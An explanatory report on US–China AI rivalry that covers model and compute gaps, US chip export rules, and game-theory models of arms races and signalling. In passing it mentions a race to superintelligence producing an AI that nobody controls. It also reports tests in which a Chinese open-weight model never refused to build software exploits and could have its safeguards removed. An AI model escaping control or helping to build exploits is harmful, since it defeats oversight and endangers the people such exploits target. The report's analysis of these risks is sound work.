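# US–China AI competition: does safety policy help or hurt relations between the two countries?

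## What are the two countries competing over, and what counts as safety policy?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and each government treats the other as its main rival in AI. American companies make the strongest models and design the best chips. Chinese companies trail by some months on models, publish most of theirs for anyone to download, and have much less computing power. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to preserve its lead in computing power by limiting which AI chips can go to China. In September 2026 the two governments also set up official talks on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Supporters defend both policies as ways of making AI safer. But the US treats China as part of the danger when it limits chips and as a partner in the talks, so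 the effect of "safety policy" on relations depends a good deal on which policy one means.

### What the rivalry is about

The most visible contest is over frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead. Their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

Training such a model and running it for millions of users takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, a resource known in the field as compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US chip rules are mainly about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. OpenAI needed roughly 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and a comparable effort could take millions by 2030, according to the paper. American companies have far more money to spend on compute. In *Competing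 AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest some $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Chinese companies compete hardest on adoption. Most of their best models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, adapt and run the model. Most top American models stay closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, reported that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026, making it the largest family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Low prices explain much of this adoption. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*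 (2026), Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models cost up to 50 times less for routine work. Chan notes that American companies still earn far more from their models, but in doing so have given up some of the world's developers.

Military use is harder to see from outside. A commission of the Atlantic Council (2026), another Washington think tank, counted at least two US operations with confirmed use of AI, in Venezuela and Iran. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

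The US and China may not be competing for the same thing. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want cheap, efficient models in factories, hospitals, cars and robots, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. If that is right, a few months' delay at the frontier hurts China less than many Americans suppose. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the US-led controls, which suggests that the government sees the controls as a serious obstacle.

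### Who acts

Several parts of the US government make AI policy towards China. President Trump bargains with Xi Jinping in person. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes part in the AI dialogue and is to chair a new bilateral board on investment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including Chinese ones, for capabilities and dangers. Congress can tighten the rules by law, and in mid-November 2026 its China hawks were pushing three bills to restrict technology exports further, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

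Companies lobby in opposite directions. The Business Times described Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November, as perhaps Washington's strongest advocate of selling AI hardware to China. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on compute and action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Chinese officials are also divided. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society sorts them into "security hawks" and "development boosters" in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's forum of specialists on the May 2026 summit. Her example is the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that needs a US licence for sale to China. Chinese AI companies want it, and the Trump administration approved sales, but the Chinese government held them up because the hawks feared that H200s would deepen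 dependence on American technology and slow the growth of China's own chip industry. So when one government relaxes a restriction, the other may not accept the offer.

### Where each side stood in late 2026

Estimates from 2026 put the American lead in models at between about two and twelve months. For the most recent, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so China is ahead by about three months among models that anyone can download.

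Others see a wider gap. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In April, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured an average gap of four months between open and closed models from January to May.

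Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tests cover different skills, and testers disagree about where the Chinese models are weak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills, compared with four months overall. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the frontier in hacking and further behind in general. A single release can also change opinion. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers soon reported, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. By late November opinion had shifted, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may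 fall behind*, raised the prospect of a nine-month gap.

All these figures compare public models. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a comparison of open-weight models leaves out any Chinese model whose developer hasn't released the weights. A reasonable range for the gap is three to nine months, with the low end applying to general benchmark scores.

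The gap in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers can use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips are installed. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with a combined computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

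The 90% interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between about 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so it is far smaller even at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to just 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

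For total national compute, rather than a single site, Wang gives the United States about seven times China's capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine times. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find a ratio of 25, but they compare the output of those two companies. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Huawei is not China's only source of chips. Chan says Chinese laboratories also rent computing time abroad and use smuggled chips. Domestic makers supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held 90% or more before 2023. China's clear advantage is electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies warn of a shortage of power for their data centres.

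People's views on safety policy depend partly on how they measure the American lead. Someone who measures it as a few months of research will worry about any rule that slows an American laboratory. Parrack measures it as a nine-to-one advantage in compute and concludes that the United States has room to go slower.

### Three kinds of safety policy

A denial measure keeps a technology from the other country. The main example is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's limits on chip exports, though people dispute whether these are a safety measure or just an attempt to stay ahead.

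A self-restraint measure is a rule or promise by which a country or company limits its own AI development or use. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. State laws that bind American developers also count, as would a deliberate slowdown of the kind Parrack has in mind.

A joint measure is something both governments agree to do, such as hold talks or share warnings. One example is the incident channel of September 2026, a direct line for the two governments to report serious AI incidents to each other.

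It usually helps to ask whose conduct a measure limits, but Washington and Beijing can answer differently. Anthropic presented its restricted release of Mythos as caution about its own product, but according to Lee, officials in Beijing at first took it for American hype or a pretext for denying China access. Within a few weeks, they came to worry that Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure would be exposed to a tool that Chinese defenders could not get. Lee thinks this gave them a real reason to want a joint measure, in the form of an agreement on misuse and crisis communication.

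Many arguments about "safety policy" go wrong because the parties mean different kinds of policy. Anthropic's paper calls for more denial. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Mythos in the DigiChina forum. He wants guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defence, and asks whether China could come under some shared protective arrangement. Chan supports both selective chip controls and common safety protocols, so the kinds can be combined. Critics who say that safety rules will let China win the race usually mean self-restraint at home, and their claim is about the American lead, not about how the two governments get along.

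### What would count as better or worse relations

The two governments mean different things by good relations. After the May 2026 summit, both used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that the White House used the phrase to describe deals on aircraft, farm goods and minerals, along with two new boards to manage trade and investment disputes. China used it to describe how the countries should behave: competition should stay within "proper limits", and the United States should respect China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. A US official and a Chinese official could therefore honestly disagree about whether relations had improved in the same month.

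It is safer to judge relations by what the two governments do. Useful signs include whether officials hold the talks they have scheduled, whether they keep the agreements they sign, whether either side retaliates against the other's measures or brings in new restrictions of its own, and whether they can reach each other when something goes wrong.

These signs deserve different weights. Talks are weak evidence, because both governments can hold them while changing nothing else. Promised purchases are not much better, since, as Liu observes, a buyer can delay or quietly revise them. Restraint under an agreement is stronger evidence, because it requires a government to forgo steps it might otherwise take. In Busan in October 2025, the two governments pledged to avoid steps that the other would see as major escalations, and Triolo regarded renewing that pledge as the central purpose of the May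 summit. The pledge did not appear to be renewed, so the summit was a success if judged by the number of new forums but not by Triolo's test. The signs were still mixed in mid-November, when The Business Times listed expanding export controls and a stalled trade war alongside the coming round of the AI dialogue. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution called the state of affairs "fragile stability", which seems fair. Contact during a crisis would be the strongest evidence, but it can be observed only if a crisis occurs.

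Relations between the two countries can improve or worsen independently of the size of either country's technical lead and the safety of AI itself. The new trade board may well calm disputes over soybeans and beef, but Liu expects the board not to cover advanced chips and AI, in which case calmer trade relations would do nothing directly for AI safety. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 illustrate a danger that hardly depends on diplomacy. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. Because its weights are public, users can remove the safeguards it has. Neither better relations nor a longer American lead would take those weights out of circulation.

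Other events also affect relations, most obviously tariffs. Junmin Wang, a sociologist in the DigiChina forum, describes a "dizzying" confrontation in spring 2025, followed by six months of mutual de-escalation before the May summit, where the governments reportedly planned to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods on each side. Any improvement over those months might be partly due to AI policy, but trade is the more likely cause. The war in Iran threatens China's energy supplies and has given Trump a reason to want Xi's help. Xi also warned in May that mishandling the Taiwan issue could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", but the White House summary did not mention Taiwan.

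Taiwan is also hard to separate from AI because the island's chipmaker TSMC makes chips for much of the world's AI hardware. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argues in the same forum that H200 purchases would tie Chinese AI companies more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan, and that this may make the deal harder for Beijing to accept. When Chinese officials delay an order of H200s, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are responding to American export policy, protecting Huawei's market or avoiding dependence on Taiwan.

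## How could a safety measure improve or worsen relations?

Governments find it as hard as outsiders do to tell why a rival delays an order or builds a data centre, but they have to act on their guesses. Political scientists developed a theory of how this uncertainty affects arms races decades before anyone applied it to AI. The theory explains how a measure that one government regards as protection can alarm another, and when a measure can reassure instead.

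### The security dilemma

The standard account comes from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). States have to protect themselves because no higher authority enforces their agreements. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, but that British superiority posed no such risk to Germany. He overlooked Germany's colonies and merchant shipping, which Britain could seize in any quarrel.

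According to Jervis, the strongest force behind the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that expects ruin will react to the first ambiguous sign of cheating, but one that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviets got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Americans are having much the same argument about AI, between those who measure their country's lead in months and those who measure it in computing power.

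Technology also affects relations. If governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, each can build defences without alarming the other. And when defence is cheaper than attack, each side can respond to the other's build-up with a smaller one of its own, so arms races tend to die down. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same chips can be used in a hospital or a military laboratory, and a model that finds software flaws can help people patch them or exploit them. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence overall.

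### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose each government chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain its AI development or race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
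| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments get their best result by restraining together. But a government that restrains alone gets nothing, so it needs some confidence in the other. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will therefore race if each thinks the other has a 60% chance of restraining.

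Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when a cooperator loses less if the other side cheats. Suppose the two governments agree on verification that would reveal cheating early enough to limit the damage, and that this raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 1/2. Breaking one big bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, because neither side can lose much before it notices the other cheating.

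A chip control could push the two countries' thresholds apart. If it protects the US against a Chinese sprint, the American payoff for restraining alone might rise to 1. It might also cut China's payoff for restraining alone to −1. The American threshold would then fall to 1/2, and the Chinese threshold would rise to 3/4. Suppose each side thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will restrain. Before the control, both would restrain. Afterwards, the US still would, but China would race. Once American officials foresaw this, they would race too, even though the control had made restraint safer for the US.

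That result depends on which payoffs the control changes. If it also lowers China's payoff for racing alone from 3 to 1, China's threshold falls to 1/2 and the control helps. This is roughly the best argument for chip limits as a route to cooperation, because a country that can't win a race has less reason to start one.

Jervis argues that coercion is unlikely to work unless it makes a breakdown of cooperation the worst outcome for the other side. Otherwise the other side can refuse to cooperate, and over time it will probably conclude that the coercing state is aggressive. In the example, China would prefer to give way only if its payoff from both sides racing were below −1.

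### When racing pays whatever the other side does

Most of this reasoning fails if a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3. Each government then does better by racing, whether the other restrains (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, because even a government certain of the other's restraint would race. Verification that only raises the lone restrainer's payoff to 1 doesn't help either, because racing would still get 2. Inspectors would have to catch a racer early enough to bring the payoff from racing alone below 4.

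Repeated rounds can also keep the two governments from racing. If a government expects its rival to answer one betrayal by racing in every later round, betrayal gains it 1 now but loses it 2 in each of those rounds. Restraint is then at least as good as betrayal, as long as the chance of a further round is always at least 1/3.

But a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might have a last round. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear that superintelligence would give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. That country could stop caring how others would treat it, so anyone who expects such an advantage has good reason to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that the advantage is technically possible, but rivals may fear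 it anyway.

The argument that the race is a stag hunt depends on winning being dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence might start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls or disrupt a state's own political system. If those risks are more than negligible, both governments would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and each would race only because it feared the other would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

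Two rivals gain from agreeing to develop AI safely only if the risk of disaster is large enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game. In each round, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever the opponent does (2.4 rather than 1 in one case, 2 rather than 0.6 in the other). Without any risk of disaster, two players who always choose unsafe development expect 68 points each over the whole game, while two who always choose safe development expect 59. The 68 falls in proportion to the chance that an unsafe player loses everything, so mutual safety becomes the better outcome once that chance exceeds about 13%. Below that level, an agreement to always choose safe development would leave both players worse off than if they both always raced.

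People who disagree about whether the US and China could agree on restraint may be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. They may also be wrong about what the other country is trying to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, which fits Chan's view that China is more interested in factories and hospitals. Jervis found a precedent in a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did, and it favoured building.

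The stag hunt looks like the better model for superintelligence if one takes loss of control seriously. Ordinary commercial and military AI looks closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a country can benefit from a lead without much risk to itself.

### Who is playing?

The United States and China are not single players. The security hawks and development boosters whom Lee describes would disagree about the Chinese payoffs, and Nvidia and Anthropic would disagree about the American ones. Jervis himself noted, in an essay on arms control, that this kind of theory explains conflict in terms of states rather than bureaucracies or interest groups.

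*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes races purely between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. The first kind could emerge especially when governments gave developers broad freedom and ignored the risks. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop two American companies from racing each other.

Patell and Guest reply that companies and the state are closer than they look. The US government already buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and these ties may grow. A rival may also believe the ties are closer than they are. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The argument convincingly explains why Beijing would fear American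 companies, since it will react to what they can do whoever directs them, but it is weaker on restraint because a government can offer only as much as it can impose on its own companies.

### Spirals and deterrence

Apart from payoffs, a lot depends on what each government believes about the other. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis describes two opposite mistakes. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each believes the other is aggressive, relies on threats and so confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' will to resist, perhaps because it took their offers of compromise for weakness. Whether threats or concessions make things worse therefore depends on what the rival wants, and Jervis concludes that supporters of the two models mostly disagree about that.

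A spiral of hostility can worsen when one side fails to see how its actions look to the other. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation which claimed the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. American officials who regard chip limits as self-defence could easily read Chinese protests the same way.

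However, rising hostility does not prove that a spiral is at work. The United States imposed an oil embargo on Japan in 1941, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than allow it. On this reading, the embargo was not simply a denial measure that backfired.

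*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, offers a checklist for deciding which model applies. Concessions are more dangerous if the other state is a conscious aggressor, is strong, makes illegitimate demands, or wants something that would add to its power to take more. China is strong, and computing power would add to its power in this way, so those two points weigh against concessions on chips. But standing firm is riskier, according to the notes, if the other state sincerely believes its demands are legitimate. Americans who agree on all of this can still disagree about Beijing's aims.

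Jervis advises a government that can't be sure to choose a policy that won't fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. The policy should combine firmness with promises and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admits that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot get that safety. This can happen when each side feels safe only with a larger army than the other's. Similarly, if American and Chinese leaders feel safe only when their own country leads in AI, reassurance cannot satisfy both.

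### Costly signals

Even where reassurance could work, the other side has to believe it. A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions credibly because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out that reassurance depends mainly on trustworthy states being more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model of the security dilemma in laboratory experiments, and in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* they report strong support for the direction of the effects. However, players in a laboratory have far less to lose than governments.

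A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts signals by when and how the sender pays:

- **Tying hands:** a government makes a public commitment, for example to test AI models, and loses face if it breaks it.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays from the start, for example by setting up licensing rules or testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** it accepts a continuing burden, such as regular verification or an accounting of the chips in data centres.
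- **Reducible costs:** it pays up front but can earn the cost back depending on how it acts, as with investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

Patell and Guest try these signals on the hardest case, in which the US is certain to get AI that could overwhelm its rivals and must persuade them that it would not use it to threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", though it limits how a country uses AI rather than how fast it develops it. Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive US would accept them too and wait, since it would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable. Public promises are weak because a dominant state would worry less about its reputation, and leaders or their aims can change. They see more promise in escrow, where the US would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its word,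 but those assets would have to be worth more to it than domination.

Reassurance may be easier in practice, because a rival needs less of it to hold back from war if it doubts that such an advantage is possible or that the US would abuse it. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", which proves little because a government can offer it without giving anything up. They still value regular talks, because officials can use them to negotiate commitments that require larger sacrifices and to notice when the other side's aims are changing.

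The signal also has to be unambiguous. Anthropic presumably gave up sales when it restricted access to Mythos, but a company that only wanted to keep the model from China would have done the same. The restriction alone could not resolve the suspicion in Beijing that Lee describes.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

The example above treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models *n* teams that race to build the first powerful AI and choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

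Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*, so teams take fewer precautions as enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) rise. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to compensate. If they know everyone's, the strongest team always wins, and it reduces safety just enough to keep the runner-up from competing. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

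For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor each other's. The risk falls when ability matters more relative to corner-cutting, as in the middle row. In the bottom row, where enmity is low, teams that know each other's ability are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, which matters if they need an agreement.

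This result is about knowledge of capability, so it gives a reason to worry about public rankings of American and Chinese models. It gives hardly any reason to worry about a channel for reporting incidents, unless the reports reveal how strong a model is. Sharing a method for preventing accidents is also different from sharing a test score.

The leader's formula implies that chip controls could lengthen the American lead and still make American AI more dangerous. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a control widens the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.8. But if the control also raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

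The model assumes one finish line and equal hostility between all the teams, and it leaves out governments and negotiations. It also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, so a desperate team that is behind does no harm unless it wins. In practice, a trailing developer can cause an accident without winning, and the central finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is that falling behind makes developers less careful.

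### What each theory predicts

Applied to the three kinds of safety policy, the theories lead to different expectations:

| | Denial measure | Self-restraint measure | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spiral model** | China retaliates even if its aims are defensive; easing the measure brings some easing in return | China feels less threatened and may respond in kind | Agreement becomes likelier as threats ease |
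| **Deterrence model** | China gives ground under firm pressure; easing the measure brings new demands | China takes it for weakness and presses its advantage | China agrees under pressure and uses American eagerness to extract concessions |
| **Costly signals** | Does little to reassure, since a hostile US would also want it | Reassures if a US bent on dominance would refuse to pay the cost | Reassures if it includes inspection or another real cost; talks alone change little |
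| **Race model** | Makes the leader safer only if the longer lead outweighs the added enmity | Costs little with a long lead, but may hand victory to a less careful rival in a close race | Lowers risk by reducing enmity, but may raise it by revealing capabilities |

Chinese retaliation against a chip limit would not show whether the spiral or the deterrence model applies, because an ambitious rival might retaliate as readily as a frightened one. Jervis says of the Cold War that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that scholars need the archives to tell which. Nobody outside the Chinese government has the records of its decisions on AI.

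China's response to a US concession is more informative. If the US loosens a limit and China then relaxes one of its own, that supports the spiral model. If China makes new demands instead, that supports the deterrence model. If China declines the offer, as it did for a time with the H200, it may fear dependence in a way that American goodwill can't change.

Talks on joint measures fit the deterrence model better if they begin soon after new pressure, and the spiral model better if they begin after the pressure eases, unless a tariff deal or a war elsewhere explains the timing. Self-restraint is harder to test, because China might copy an American rule for its own reasons. The clearest case would be China matching a burdensome American limit that it had no domestic reason to adopt.

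## What do the US chip controls restrict, and are they a safety measure?

A company that wants to send a listed chip to China must apply to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends largely on BIS's published review policy. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but may well approve one under "case-by-case review". Since 2022 the US has repeatedly changed which chips need a licence, which buyers the rules cover and how BIS reviews applications. Most changes tightened the controls, but several in 2025 loosened them.

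### The first rules and the chips designed around them

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered only chips that met two speed thresholds. A chip's calculating speed, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in US–China relations because it stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China.

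Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, the link-speed condition disappeared. The main measure became total processing performance, or TPP:

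TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

The 2 is there because multiplying and adding count as two operations. Manufacturers usually include both in the advertised speed, so in practice one multiplies that speed by the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, the rule uses the highest result. It excludes advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros.

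A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a company could avoid the licence requirement by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones. In a lower band, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for fairly dense chips, an exporter can avoid a full licence by notifying BIS first.

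Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the lower band. The manufacturers' published speeds for 16-bit numbers give these results:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

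The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density is about 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold for a chip of its strength. The H200's TPP is more than three times the level at which a full licence is required.

The H20 has about a seventh of the H200's TPP, but it can read data from its memory five-sixths as fast. Training a model depends mostly on calculating speed, while running a finished model for users, known as inference, often depends more on memory. The H20 was therefore much more useful to Chinese companies than its TPP suggests.

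The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. When the US later abandoned another rule that had repeated this requirement, some lawyers wondered whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

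### Memory, factories and the diffusion rule

In December 2024 the US restricted things China would need to make AI chips itself. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published on 5 December covered additional equipment for making advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It also extended American jurisdiction to some goods made abroad with American technology. At the same time, BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List of buyers who need special permission, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

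The Biden administration's last big step was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January 2025. It divided the world into tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, embargoed countries such as China could buy hardly any, and most others faced caps on the computing power they could import. A company based in the middle tier could get permission to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced processors by the end of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS intended the allocations to stay one generation behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models.

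The rule also controlled AI models themselves for the first time. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

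### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia reported in a filing to investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter applied to chips with the H20's memory or link speed, so it closed the gap that TPP had left. But in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology.

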